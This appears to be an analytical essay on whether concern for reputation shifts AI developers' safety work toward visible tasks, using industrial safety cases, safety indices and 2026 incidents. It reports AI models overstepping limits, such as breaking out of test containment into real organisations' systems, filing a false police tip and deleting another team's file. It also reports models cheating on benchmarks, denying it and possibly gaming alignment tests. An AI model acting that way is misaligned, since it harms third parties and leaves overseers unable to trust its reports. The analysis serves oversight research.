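The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes a bonus plan at a BP refinery in which cost counted for 50 percent and safety for 10 percent. In 2003 and 2004, the only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which leaves out deaths. The refinery's process-safety staff tracked equipment inspections, relief-valve tests and the completion of safety fixes, but these figures did not count toward anyone's bonus.

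OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, gave BP a similar incentive. An investigator quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* said that OSHA concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. OSHA had carried out only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had a history of fatal accidents. A low injury rate could therefore help a refinery avoid inspections that might have found the more dangerous problems.

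The misreading is well documented, and there is also some evidence that effort was misdirected. In 2004 managers greatly expanded a programme in which people watched colleagues at work and pointed out unsafe acts. Nearly all employees received training, and they reported 48,000 observations that year, but the programme didn't usually cover process safety. Managers had argued in 2001 that unsafe acts caused 90 percent of the refinery's injuries. Even if that figure was right, it didn't show what might cause an explosion.

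Meanwhile, BP's process-safety function had weakened. After merging with Amoco in 1999, BP broke up Amoco's central safety organisation, which saved money but left process safety without a line to senior refinery executives. Unrewarded work declined while rewarded work grew, as multitask theory would predict. But BP had a simpler reason to neglect process safety, since maintenance costs money and half the bonus depended on cost. If BP would have made the cuts without the injury measure, the measure didn't displace any process-safety work. The Baker Panel didn't find enough information to say whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety projects to save costs. Pitcher (2007) reported that BP "strongly disagreed" with the Chemical Safety Board's conclusions about the company's safety culture.

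Misreading can't be the whole explanation either. A study that the refinery's managers shared with executives in London in 2002 found overdue inspections and more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years, and warned of a possible major accident. Executives who had read it had better evidence on process safety than the injury rate.

The case also differs from the 1991 model, in which nobody could measure the contractor's care. BP's own staff were already measuring much of the neglected work, so BP could have rewarded it or at least reported the figures to senior managers. It later did report them, and by January 2013 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board was satisfied that senior executives received process-safety indicators and used them to improve performance. AI developers might likewise be able to measure much of their hidden work internally, even if they can't show the results to outsiders.

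### Transocean's safety bonuses

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill. Transocean owned the rig, and BP had hired it to drill the well. Company officials had flown out that day partly to praise the crew for having no injuries that led to missed work. A Chemical Safety Board investigator saw an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City, Insurance Journal reported.

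Transocean then told shareholders that 2010 had been the best year for safety in its history, "notwithstanding the tragic loss of life". It based this claim on the rate of recordable incidents and a rate of their potential severity. Safety made up a quarter of executives' cash bonuses, according to Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011), and the chief executive's total bonus was $374,062. In a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Transocean (2011) said the 2010 awards were 44.8 percent of their target.

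Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, pointed out that the statistics ignored the 11 deaths. Counting them would not have changed the incident rate much. The rate is the number of incidents per 200,000 hours worked, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A company with 15,000 workers and a rate of 0.77 has about 115 incidents a year, so 11 more would raise the rate only to about 0.84. A simple incident rate gives a death the same weight as a minor injury and doesn't count the loss of a rig.

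Transocean told its shareholders that four of its employees died in accidents on its rigs in 2009, even though its incident rate that year, 0.77, was the lowest it had ever recorded. In response, the company withheld all executive bonuses for 2009 "to underscore the company's commitment to safety", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in National Wildlife Federation's *Gulf Spill Rig Owner*. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission later asked Transocean why it had withheld bonuses over deaths in 2008 and 2009 but paid them for 2010.

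Transocean's 2010 bonuses show that the company chose a bad measure of safety and took it too seriously, but they are much weaker evidence of misdirected effort. The company decided on them after the year was over, so they can't have caused the explosion. Executives could only have responded to what they expected beforehand. Their plan rewarded a low incident rate, which may have encouraged them to focus on minor injuries. But they also had reason to think that deaths would cost them their whole bonus, which would have given them an incentive to do any work that prevented fatal accidents, whether or not anybody saw it. Paying bonuses for 2010 made the threat of losing them less believable.

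### Executive pay and responsibility measures

Many large companies now tie some executive pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) measures, which are related to the older measure of injury rates. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita (2022) found that just over half of the companies in the S&P 100 index used ESG measures in setting the chief executive's pay.

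Bebchuk and Tallarita object that the measures cover only some aspects of the welfare of some of the people a company affects. Because of the multitask problem, using these measures may leave those people worse off overall. They also found that, in almost all cases, it was difficult or impossible for outsiders to judge whether the goals gave the chief executive a real incentive or were just another way to pay more. Transocean's executives collected bonuses under a plan with the same weakness, since even the regulator had to ask how the company had calculated its safety statistics.

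Chen's model gives a reason to tie part of a manager's pay to what the company actually does for the environment: the manager then has a direct reason to do more and gains less from misleading investors. This works only if someone can measure the actual results, which Bebchuk and Tallarita doubt. Still, removing a poor measure doesn't necessarily help. If BP had dropped the injury rate from its bonus plan and changed nothing else, the plan would still have put 50 percent of its weight on cost, with none on safety. A low-powered incentive for safety protects hidden work only if the rewards for cutting costs are low-powered too.

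Chen suggests that companies could link pay to long-term results through clawbacks, which let them take back money they have already paid. Neglected maintenance may take years to cause an accident, so clawbacks suit hidden prevention better than annual bonuses do. A company willing to use a clawback can penalize an executive whose neglect led to an accident, though it can't use one to reward an executive for preventing an accident.

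## Which AI safety activities outsiders can see and reward

BP wrote down what counted toward its managers' bonuses, but no such list exists for an AI developer's reputation. The closest substitutes are public rankings that grade developers on safety, and even careful graders can count only what they can observe.

### Seeing the work and crediting the result

The table sorts ten kinds of safety work by whether outsiders can see it and whether they can credit a good outcome to it.

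| Activity | Can outsiders observe the work? | Can they credit a good outcome to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published evaluations | Yes, though often not the full method | Sometimes, if a test finds a danger and the company then fixes it |
| System cards (reports issued with a model) | Yes | Rarely, because a card mostly describes other work |
| Safety frameworks (a company's written rules for severe risks) | The text, but not whether staff follow it | Rarely, unless the company openly holds a model back under its rules |
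| Pledges | The promise | Only once keeping it costs something |
| Research papers | Yes | Often, if other people use the method |
| Outside testing | Partly, if the testers may publish | Sometimes, as with published evaluations |
| Protection of model files | Barely | No |
| Internal monitoring | Only what the company reports | Only if the company reveals what it caught |
| Unpublished alignment work | No | Weakly, through the released model's behaviour |
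| Quiet decisions to delay | No | No |

Anyone can read a pledge, but it proves little until keeping it would hurt the company that made it. Several developers had promised to pause on their own if their models came close to certain dangers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit grades AI companies twice a year, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped those promises. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic still ranked first, with the same C+ as in the previous edition, though it might have scored higher if it had kept its promise.

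Outsiders can't see the effort that goes into unpublished alignment work. The work affects how the finished model behaves, which anyone with access to the model can test. But if the model turns out to be honest and careful, they can't tell whether the alignment team, the training data or luck was responsible.

A company can make some hidden work visible by announcing it. Without an announcement, outsiders can't tell whether a release was delayed by unfinished safety tests, a bug or a shortage of chips. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that, after a series of incidents with misbehaving models, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Outsiders can give the companies credit for slowing down, but they have to take the companies' word for how fast the training would otherwise have gone.

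Companies also have good reasons to keep some work hidden. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything about its safety work because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead gives outside evaluators access to private information so they can publish their conclusions.

External testing may come late, however. OpenAI disclosed that it finished only after the company's own staff had been using the model widely for some time, and no other company in the index disclosed as much. Until external testing finishes, only the developer's own monitoring is likely to catch what the model does wrong.

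### What the AI Safety Index counts

The Future of Life Institute is openly trying to create a reputational reward with the index. In a short summary, it explains that competition may favour profit over safety, and that the index is meant to counter this by making companies' safety practices visible and comparable (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies from published documents, news reports, other organisations' tests and a survey, which five of the nine answered. A panel of seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas. The overall score weights the six areas equally, but within each area the experts decide how much each indicator matters.

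The next table sorts the 37 indicators by the kind of evidence they depend on. The sorting involves some judgement, since the institute doesn't publish such a breakdown.

| Area | Documents and statements | Practices, mostly as companies describe them | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Current harms | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential safety | 2 | 2 | 0 |
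| Governance and accountability | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Information sharing | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Estimated share of overall score | 49% | 34% | 17% |

A company can satisfy the indicators in the first column by writing, signing or publishing something, such as a whistleblowing policy or a research paper. The middle column covers real practices, such as testing for dangerous abilities or monitoring models that staff use internally, but outsiders know about these mainly from the companies' own descriptions. The last column includes safety tests that other organisations run, the record of serious incidents, and how companies have treated staff who raised concerns.

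About half of the score is based on documents, a third on practices that companies report themselves, and a sixth on evidence that doesn't depend mainly on the companies' word. These shares assume that the experts weigh every indicator in an area equally, which they probably don't. Meta, for example, had a reasonable whistleblowing policy, but the experts marked it down because the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Four companies had no safety framework but still received a little credit for signing general safety commitments, which one expert dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference".

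The institute says that it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it, and that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. In the example of the ten engineers, the evaluation report would be relevant to at least two indicators, but the security work would not be directly relevant to any.

A company can earn credit for describing its security, though. The experts credited Google DeepMind for how its framework uses RAND's security levels. That credit was for the text, so the company would have received it whether or not its defences had reached the levels described.

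The three leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all got their best grades for information sharing and their worst for existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling much more capable systems. This pattern fits a tilt toward visible work, but it could also arise because existential safety is harder. Any company can publish the instructions it gives its chatbot, but nobody yet knows how to control a system far more capable than people, so the grades might look much the same if no one cared about reputation.

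### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index counts

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators. Developers can meet nearly 90 of these just by disclosing information, such as the energy used in training or the terms of use. About a dozen also require them to act, for example by assessing a model's risks before releasing it, running a bug bounty (a reward for people who report flaws) or letting a third party see the training data. The scorers relied on public information and on reports that companies wrote for the index.

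The index measures transparency, as intended, but this makes it a poor ranking of safety. One of its 100 indicators concerns theft of model weights, and a developer satisfies it by disclosing its security measures. A developer that thoroughly described mediocre defences would get the point, while one that kept excellent defences secret would not.

AI developers' average disclosure score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from the new indicators that Wan and colleagues introduced and from companies they had not scored before, but some developers also stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. We would expect disclosure to grow if concern for reputation strongly pushed developers toward all visible work.

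Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, extra disclosure soon stops bringing rewards, and companies lose the incentive to assign it engineers who might otherwise do work outsiders can't see.

AI companies tend to publish evaluations of what their models can do and what risks they pose, but reveal very little about training data and computing power. Outsiders would see both kinds of disclosure, so the difference may be that training details are more useful to rivals.

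### Testing the models directly

Gray Swan, an AI security firm, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Its researchers write their own benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), run new models on them and publish every result. All scores on the tracker's 17 benchmarks are based on how models behave, and documents earn no credit.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a shortcut that fools the scoring instead of doing the job properly. The benchmark tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.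 A customer can use a gap that wide to choose between the models without reading either company's safety policies.

Tests like these let a company gain from alignment work it never publishes, as long as the work improves the model's behaviour. In the reputation model, they give outsiders a more precise signal of something that was almost hidden before.

Outsiders can't judge a developer's security by questioning its model, because the model gives the same answers whether or not its weights are well protected. Better measures of behaviour might even weaken the developer's incentive to work on security, because outsiders may then give less weight to vague signs that security is good.

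A low cheating rate also doesn't show whether the alignment team made the model more honest in general or trained it to avoid the particular shortcuts that testers tend to look for. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which prevents developers from training on the exact questions but not from guessing what kind of questions they are.

### What governments require

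California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) puts most of its duties on developers that train very large models and have annual revenues above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also follow the framework, and they may not make materially misleading statements about whether they do. The state's Attorney General enforces a civil penalty for violations. A framework is now better evidence than it used to be, because a company that ignores its own framework breaks the law.

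SB 53 also covers some hidden work. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights, although the developer can redact details to protect security or trade secrets. About every three months, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The summaries are exempt from public-records law, so they can improve a company's standing with the state but not with its customers.

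Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. But a theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign spy agency copied a developer's weights and nobody was hurt, this rule would not require the developer to report it.

The law doesn't require independent audits, either. An earlier draft would have required them every year, according to a summary by the bill tracker LegiPlex. The enacted version requires large developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors and to state how much assessors were involved with each new model. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) sums up the law's approach as trusting companies to design and document their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

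The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks makers of the most advanced models to assess severe risks, protect unreleased weights and report serious incidents. Much of the paperwork goes to the EU's AI Office instead of the public, so outsiders mostly see who has signed, which the AI Safety Index includes as an indicator. Wan and colleagues found that signatories were slightly more transparent than other companies, mainly about how people may use their models, but this may be because open companies are more willing to sign.

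The White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks for audits but is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The accord covers internal controls and board oversight as well as audits, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it in September 2026, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in the newsletter *AISN #83*.

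According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company that broke this pledge would mainly risk its reputation.

Outsiders can't see a company's internal controls. A good audit could earn the company credit for them, but a weak one would mostly add another document. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, describes doubts about the science of evaluation and the independence of the evaluators. The AI Safety Index panel also raised the problem of independence, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay some of their outside testers.

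### The case for rewarding publication

Security work protects one company's weights, but a published test or method can help every developer that uses it. Suppose a team could spend six months either on security that lowers the risk from its own company by 10 units, or on developing and publishing a test that lowers the risk from each of five companies, including its own, by 4 units. The test would reduce total risk by 20 units, but only 4 of those units would come from the team's own company.

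A company that considered only its own risk would choose the security work. If publishing also improved its reputation, it might choose the test instead, and displacing the hidden work would leave the public 10 units better off.

Publication also lets people check a company's claims and build on its work. The AI Safety Index, for example, reuses indicators that the nonprofit SaferAI developed for judging published frameworks and another project's list of published safety research, neither of which could exist if companies published nothing.

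Lawmakers need published evidence too. *Trust but Verify* says that if they act too early they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait they may leave people exposed to serious harm. More evidence about risks makes both mistakes less likely. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while decisions about risk depend on private judgement.

This argument supports rewarding visible work only when other people can use it. Wan and colleagues found that companies often published evaluation results without enough detail for others to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers couldn't tell whether a model had been trained on the answers. A company may get most of the reputational reward by publishing only a score, even though the score alone provides little of the public benefit.

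Wan and colleagues give credit for releasing the code and prompts behind an evaluation, since others can then repeat it. But public test questions can end up in the training data of later models. Gray Swan avoids this by keeping its questions private, which means that outsiders have to trust Gray Swan.

### When a published score is weak evidence

Even an honest company can publish a misleading result. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security firm Dreadnode, tested 22 leading models on 23 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark. The models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but in 37.1 percent of those passes the model had cheated, for example by searching the internet for a published solution or reading the answer from a file in the test system. Counting only the passes without cheating, the average success rate was 26.1 percent.

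*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar result. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five models cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

Cheating on these tasks makes a model look better at hacking than it is. Anyone using the score to judge danger would therefore be too cautious, which is the less harmful mistake. Tests of alignment could err in the other direction, because a model that has learned what testers want to see could earn an excellent score without being any safer. Developers publish their models' scores on such tests, but Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them.

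Kouremetis separated real successes from false ones by auditing all 1,518 test runs individually. Such audits are slow and much less visible than the scores they correct. According to Kouremetis, Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported pass rates near 100 percent on one public cybersecurity benchmark without such an audit. Few readers would notice the omission. An evaluation team that earns praise for publishing many results quickly may therefore skimp on checking them, which is a small multitask problem within the most visible kind of safety work.

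## Security work at AI developers

If concern for reputation leads AI developers to neglect any kind of safety work, it is most likely to be security, because outsiders can't see its successes and companies can't safely describe its methods. Security failures can also be hard to see. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms used Anthropic's models for things outside their assigned work. The access stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026. It contained the problem within 90 minutes, and nobody took any model weights. Without the tip, the contractors might have continued for much longer without hurting Anthropic's reputation with customers.

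### What a theft costs the owner

Even a developer that didn't care about its reputation would pay to protect its weights, because a rival that stole them could sell much the same service without paying to train the model. But the developer would pay only to prevent its own losses. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $4 billion, and the developer could carry out four security projects, each costing $10 million a year.

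| Project | Cut in the yearly chance of theft | Value to the owner | Value to everyone, including the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 points | $30 million | $150 million |
| B | 1.5 points | $15 million | $75 million |
| C | 0.5 points | $5 million | $25 million |
| D | 0.1 points | $1 million | $5 million |

A company that considers only its own losses will do A and B. The public would also want C, but the company skips it because most of the benefit goes to other people. D isn't worth its cost to anyone. The company would skip C even if evaluation reports earned no praise, so weak security is not evidence of displacement. Displacement occurs when the reward for visible work makes the company drop a project it would otherwise have done. For example, evaluation teams might hire so many of the available specialists that the cost of B rises above $15 million.

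The gap between private and public losses depends on who steals the model. Most of the loss falls on the owner if a competitor steals it to sell, but on the victims of fraud or hacking if criminals use it for those purposes. If a foreign intelligence agency copied the model and used it in secret, the owner might not lose any customers, however much damage the agency did. The gap probably also widens as a model ages. Developers replace their models every few months, so an old one soon loses much of its commercial value, but a thief can still misuse it.

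In 2024, RAND defined five security levels, the top two of which are meant to protect against attackers backed by states. Thefts by these attackers may be the ones that harm the owner least relative to the public. If the frontier companies are at roughly the third level, they may have stopped at about the point where further security would mostly benefit other people. But the top levels are also the hardest to reach, which could explain the same pattern.

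### What developers have promised and described

In their public security commitments, developers mostly name a standard and give little detail about how they meet it. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had activated a stricter internal standard to make its weights harder to steal, as a precaution, because it had not yet determined whether the model was capable enough to require it. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to RAND's security levels, and California now requires the largest developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights.

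Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, describes a company-wide effort that the company's security team began in early April. The effort took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. One reason for the effort was that Anthropic's new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

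This is the best available evidence on staffing, and it doesn't seem to show displacement. Anthropic put many people on hidden work months before it told the public. It took the engineers from product development, not evaluations, which suggests that security competes for staff mainly with products. But the account is Anthropic's own, published a month after the company admitted to serious lapses, when it had good reason to look diligent. The account also omits how many people normally work on security.

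The document shows that a company can describe some of its security without obviously helping attackers. For instance, Anthropic says that it reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights, and that its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. But readers can't tell how good the defences are, because a reduction could mean going from 1,000 accounts to 900 or to 10.

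The AI Safety Index reported in 2026 that it could not assess what companies invest in protecting model weights, and no leading developer seems to have published an independent audit of its security work.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

The best-known security lapses of 2026 were failures of containment, not thefts of model weights. Containment means keeping a model away from real systems during training and testing. This work is also hidden, since evaluation reports show the scores but not the barriers around the test.

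On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching records of its own tests two days later, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Among 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of a total of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

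The search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

It did find less serious ones. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes models that worked around access restrictions or submitted forms on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and it submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent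 Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out actions such as logging in and making purchases, but not submitting forms. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police had marked the tip as spam and did not know where it came from until Anthropic told them.

OpenAI's most damaging case was in Australia. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June one of the company's models got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files. OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August while reviewing older activity after the Hugging Face incident. It told the government on September 10 in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

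| Incident | Date | Developer found it | Developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models in three organisations' systems | From April | July 24 | July 27 |
| OpenAI model in the Medicare portal | June 18 | Mid-August | September 10 |
| Claude's false tip to the police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 |

Philadelphia's police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Of the 81 days between the tip and the notice to the police, 72 passed before Anthropic knew what its model had done, so the company's monitoring was much more at fault than its willingness to disclose the error.

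OpenAI also took about two months to find its incident, then waited almost four more weeks to tell the government. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI had meant to finish investigating before sending the agencies a full account, and it now says it should have shared its early findings sooner. Multitask theory would predict this mistake, because a complete account makes a better impression than an early warning, even though the warning is more useful to an agency whose website has a security flaw. But a company that didn't care about its reputation might also want to confirm the facts first.

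The government was also slow. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, read the email on September 11, told the country's cyber intelligence agency on September 15, and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22.

### Why the containment was weak

In multitask terms, a company that runs a test gets credit for the results but not for sealing the test environment properly, so engineers under pressure to produce results might put less effort into the sealing. Anthropic's account of its spring security effort partly supports this. Anthropic wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside partners. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally ran only automated checks on a sample of the records afterwards.

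One supplier's faulty setup would explain the incidents more simply than several developers separately cutting corners to look good. Anthropic says its incidents resulted from a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security firm that ran the tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, when they did. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that tests run by Irregular led to similar breaches by models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. A source told Sabin that the companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Lack of expertise probably wasn't the problem, since Irregular's chief executive co-wrote RAND's report on protecting model weights.

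The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made a similar mistake. It deliberately gave models internet access in its cybersecurity tests, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute also has a reputation to protect, but it has no customers or investors to win over, so its lapse suggests that testers in general had not caught up with what the models could do. Anthropic makes the same point about its own tests, which seemed low-risk because everything in them was fictional.

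Watching thousands of test runs as they happen takes a lot of work, so multitask theory could explain why Anthropic did so little of it. But checking whether a test machine can reach the internet takes very little effort, and a company is more likely to forget that check than to skip it for the sake of a better report.

Another explanation is that the harm fell on other people. Anthropic ran its tests on machines with no access to its own sensitive systems or customer data. Its precautions therefore protected Anthropic from its models better than they protected everyone else. We would expect this from a company that weighs its own losses more heavily than other people's, as in the example of the four projects, even if visible work earned no reward.

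The timing of Anthropic's search still gives some support to the reputation explanation. Anthropic already had the records of its tests, but it searched them for break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure made them a public issue, and it then found three incidents in two days. The company may have searched because it expected people to ask, but it had also just learned that models could do this, which would be reason enough to search. Novelty and confusion between partners seem to explain most of the weak containment, and reputation at most a small part.

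### Owning up to failures

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed their own failures, which we would not expect of developers that cared only about looking safe, especially when the victims hadn't noticed. Anthropic published its July incidents within a week of finding them, in the same year that it filed to sell shares to the public. Otherwise, the affected organisations would probably never have learned who had broken in. OpenAI had earlier disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and in September it published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models.

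However, disclosure is also visible work and can earn a developer credit for honesty. Anthropic's July report listed ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, most of them favorable to Anthropic. Once one developer has disclosed incidents, silence also becomes riskier for the others, because outsiders start to wonder what they are hiding.

Google took longer to tell the public. Its Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a test in May, and Irregular says it notified the developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents publicly only on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal had approached it. Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026) reports that Google stayed quiet because it did not consider this an example of misalignment, since the model had mistaken real companies for part of the test and then stopped. Anthropic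 had also described its July incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it published them anyway. Google did contact the affected companies.

Disclosure can increase hidden work as well as compete with it, because a company can't report incidents it hasn't found. Anthropic's search of 481 million records grew out of preparing material for METR, an outside reviewer, and that preparation turned up an incident that the company's own search had missed. The visible and hidden work were complements in this case, since gathering records for the review made the failure easier to find. In its October report, Anthropic also said it had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

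How outsiders react to disclosures will affect whether developers keep searching for incidents. The company that searches hardest will find the most, so ranking developers by the number they report will punish searching. A clean result, meanwhile, is reassuring only to someone who trusts the review. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary committee on October 6 that its own review had found no unauthorized contact with Australian government systems. OpenAI apologised at the same hearing. Conrad Stosz of the oversight group Transluce, who used to head the American government's AI testing centre, called Anthropic's October disclosure encouraging but said that it underscored the need for independent verification.

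### Data that would test the tilt claim

To show tilt, researchers would need several years of figures for a developer's staffing or spending on all its safety work, divided into visible and hidden work. Tilt would mean that the visible share rose as the reputational reward grew. Totals for security wouldn't be enough, because a security team can double while its share of the safety budget falls.

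Displacement is harder to show because it requires a comparison like Lu's, between nursing homes in states that had report cards and homes in states that didn't yet. A similar study of AI might test whether, after the AI Safety Index first graded a developer, its security staffing fell behind that of ungraded companies. But there are only a handful of leading developers, and events like the summer's break-ins affect all of them at once.

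Staff numbers don't measure the quality of security work, so the study would also need audits. Ideally, auditors would test each company's defences the same way every year, without warning the people responsible for them.

No developer seems to publish figures like these. The available numbers are scattered and come from unusual moments. Anthropic's 150 engineers were part of a temporary push, and the figure combines security with reliability and privacy. According to a Bot Mutiny headline, OpenAI put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at over $500,000 a day, which would be more than $180 million over a full year. That is a lot to spend on hidden work, but OpenAI began the review after a public embarrassment. Companies are also more likely to reveal security spending when it makes them look good, so even a large collection of such figures would be biased.

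Anthropic's search of its test records is the closest parallel to the secret inspections in the Chinese factories, because it checked work that nobody had expected anyone to examine. The search found break-ins in about one in 23,500 runs, and was later found to have missed some. Judging whether effort tilts toward visible safety work would require comparing that rate with another, such as the rate from the same search at a developer with less of a safety reputation to protect.

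## Alignment research, staff and computing power

Outsiders can see more of a developer's alignment work than of its security work. Alignment work is the research and engineering meant to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and some of it is published. But a paper doesn't show whether the developer used the method in the models it sells. Outsiders also rarely hear about failed experiments or long-running projects that have no results yet.

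Failed experiments can be very useful to other people. Suppose a team tries five ways of making a model more honest, spends three months on each, and finds one that works. If four other developers would otherwise each repeat the four failures, describing them could save 48 months of work. Writing the descriptions might take the team four months, one for each failure. Almost all of the saving would go to rivals, and readers would probably remember only the method that worked.

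Teams that outsiders judge by their papers have a reason to prefer projects that produce a publishable number, such as a 50% drop in the rate of harmful answers from one model to the next. Readers can compare that number with other teams' results, so it is a more precise signal of competence than a theoretical argument that few people can follow. We therefore expect alignment research to tilt toward quick, measurable projects. Slow projects would also shrink if they compete with quick ones for the same people and machines.

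### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023) announced a new team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use huge amounts of computing power to multiply its work. OpenAI said it was dedicating 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over four years.

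The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a less powerful model to control a more powerful one. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left. OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent, citing half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. OpenAI set budgets for computing power every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. The sources said senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

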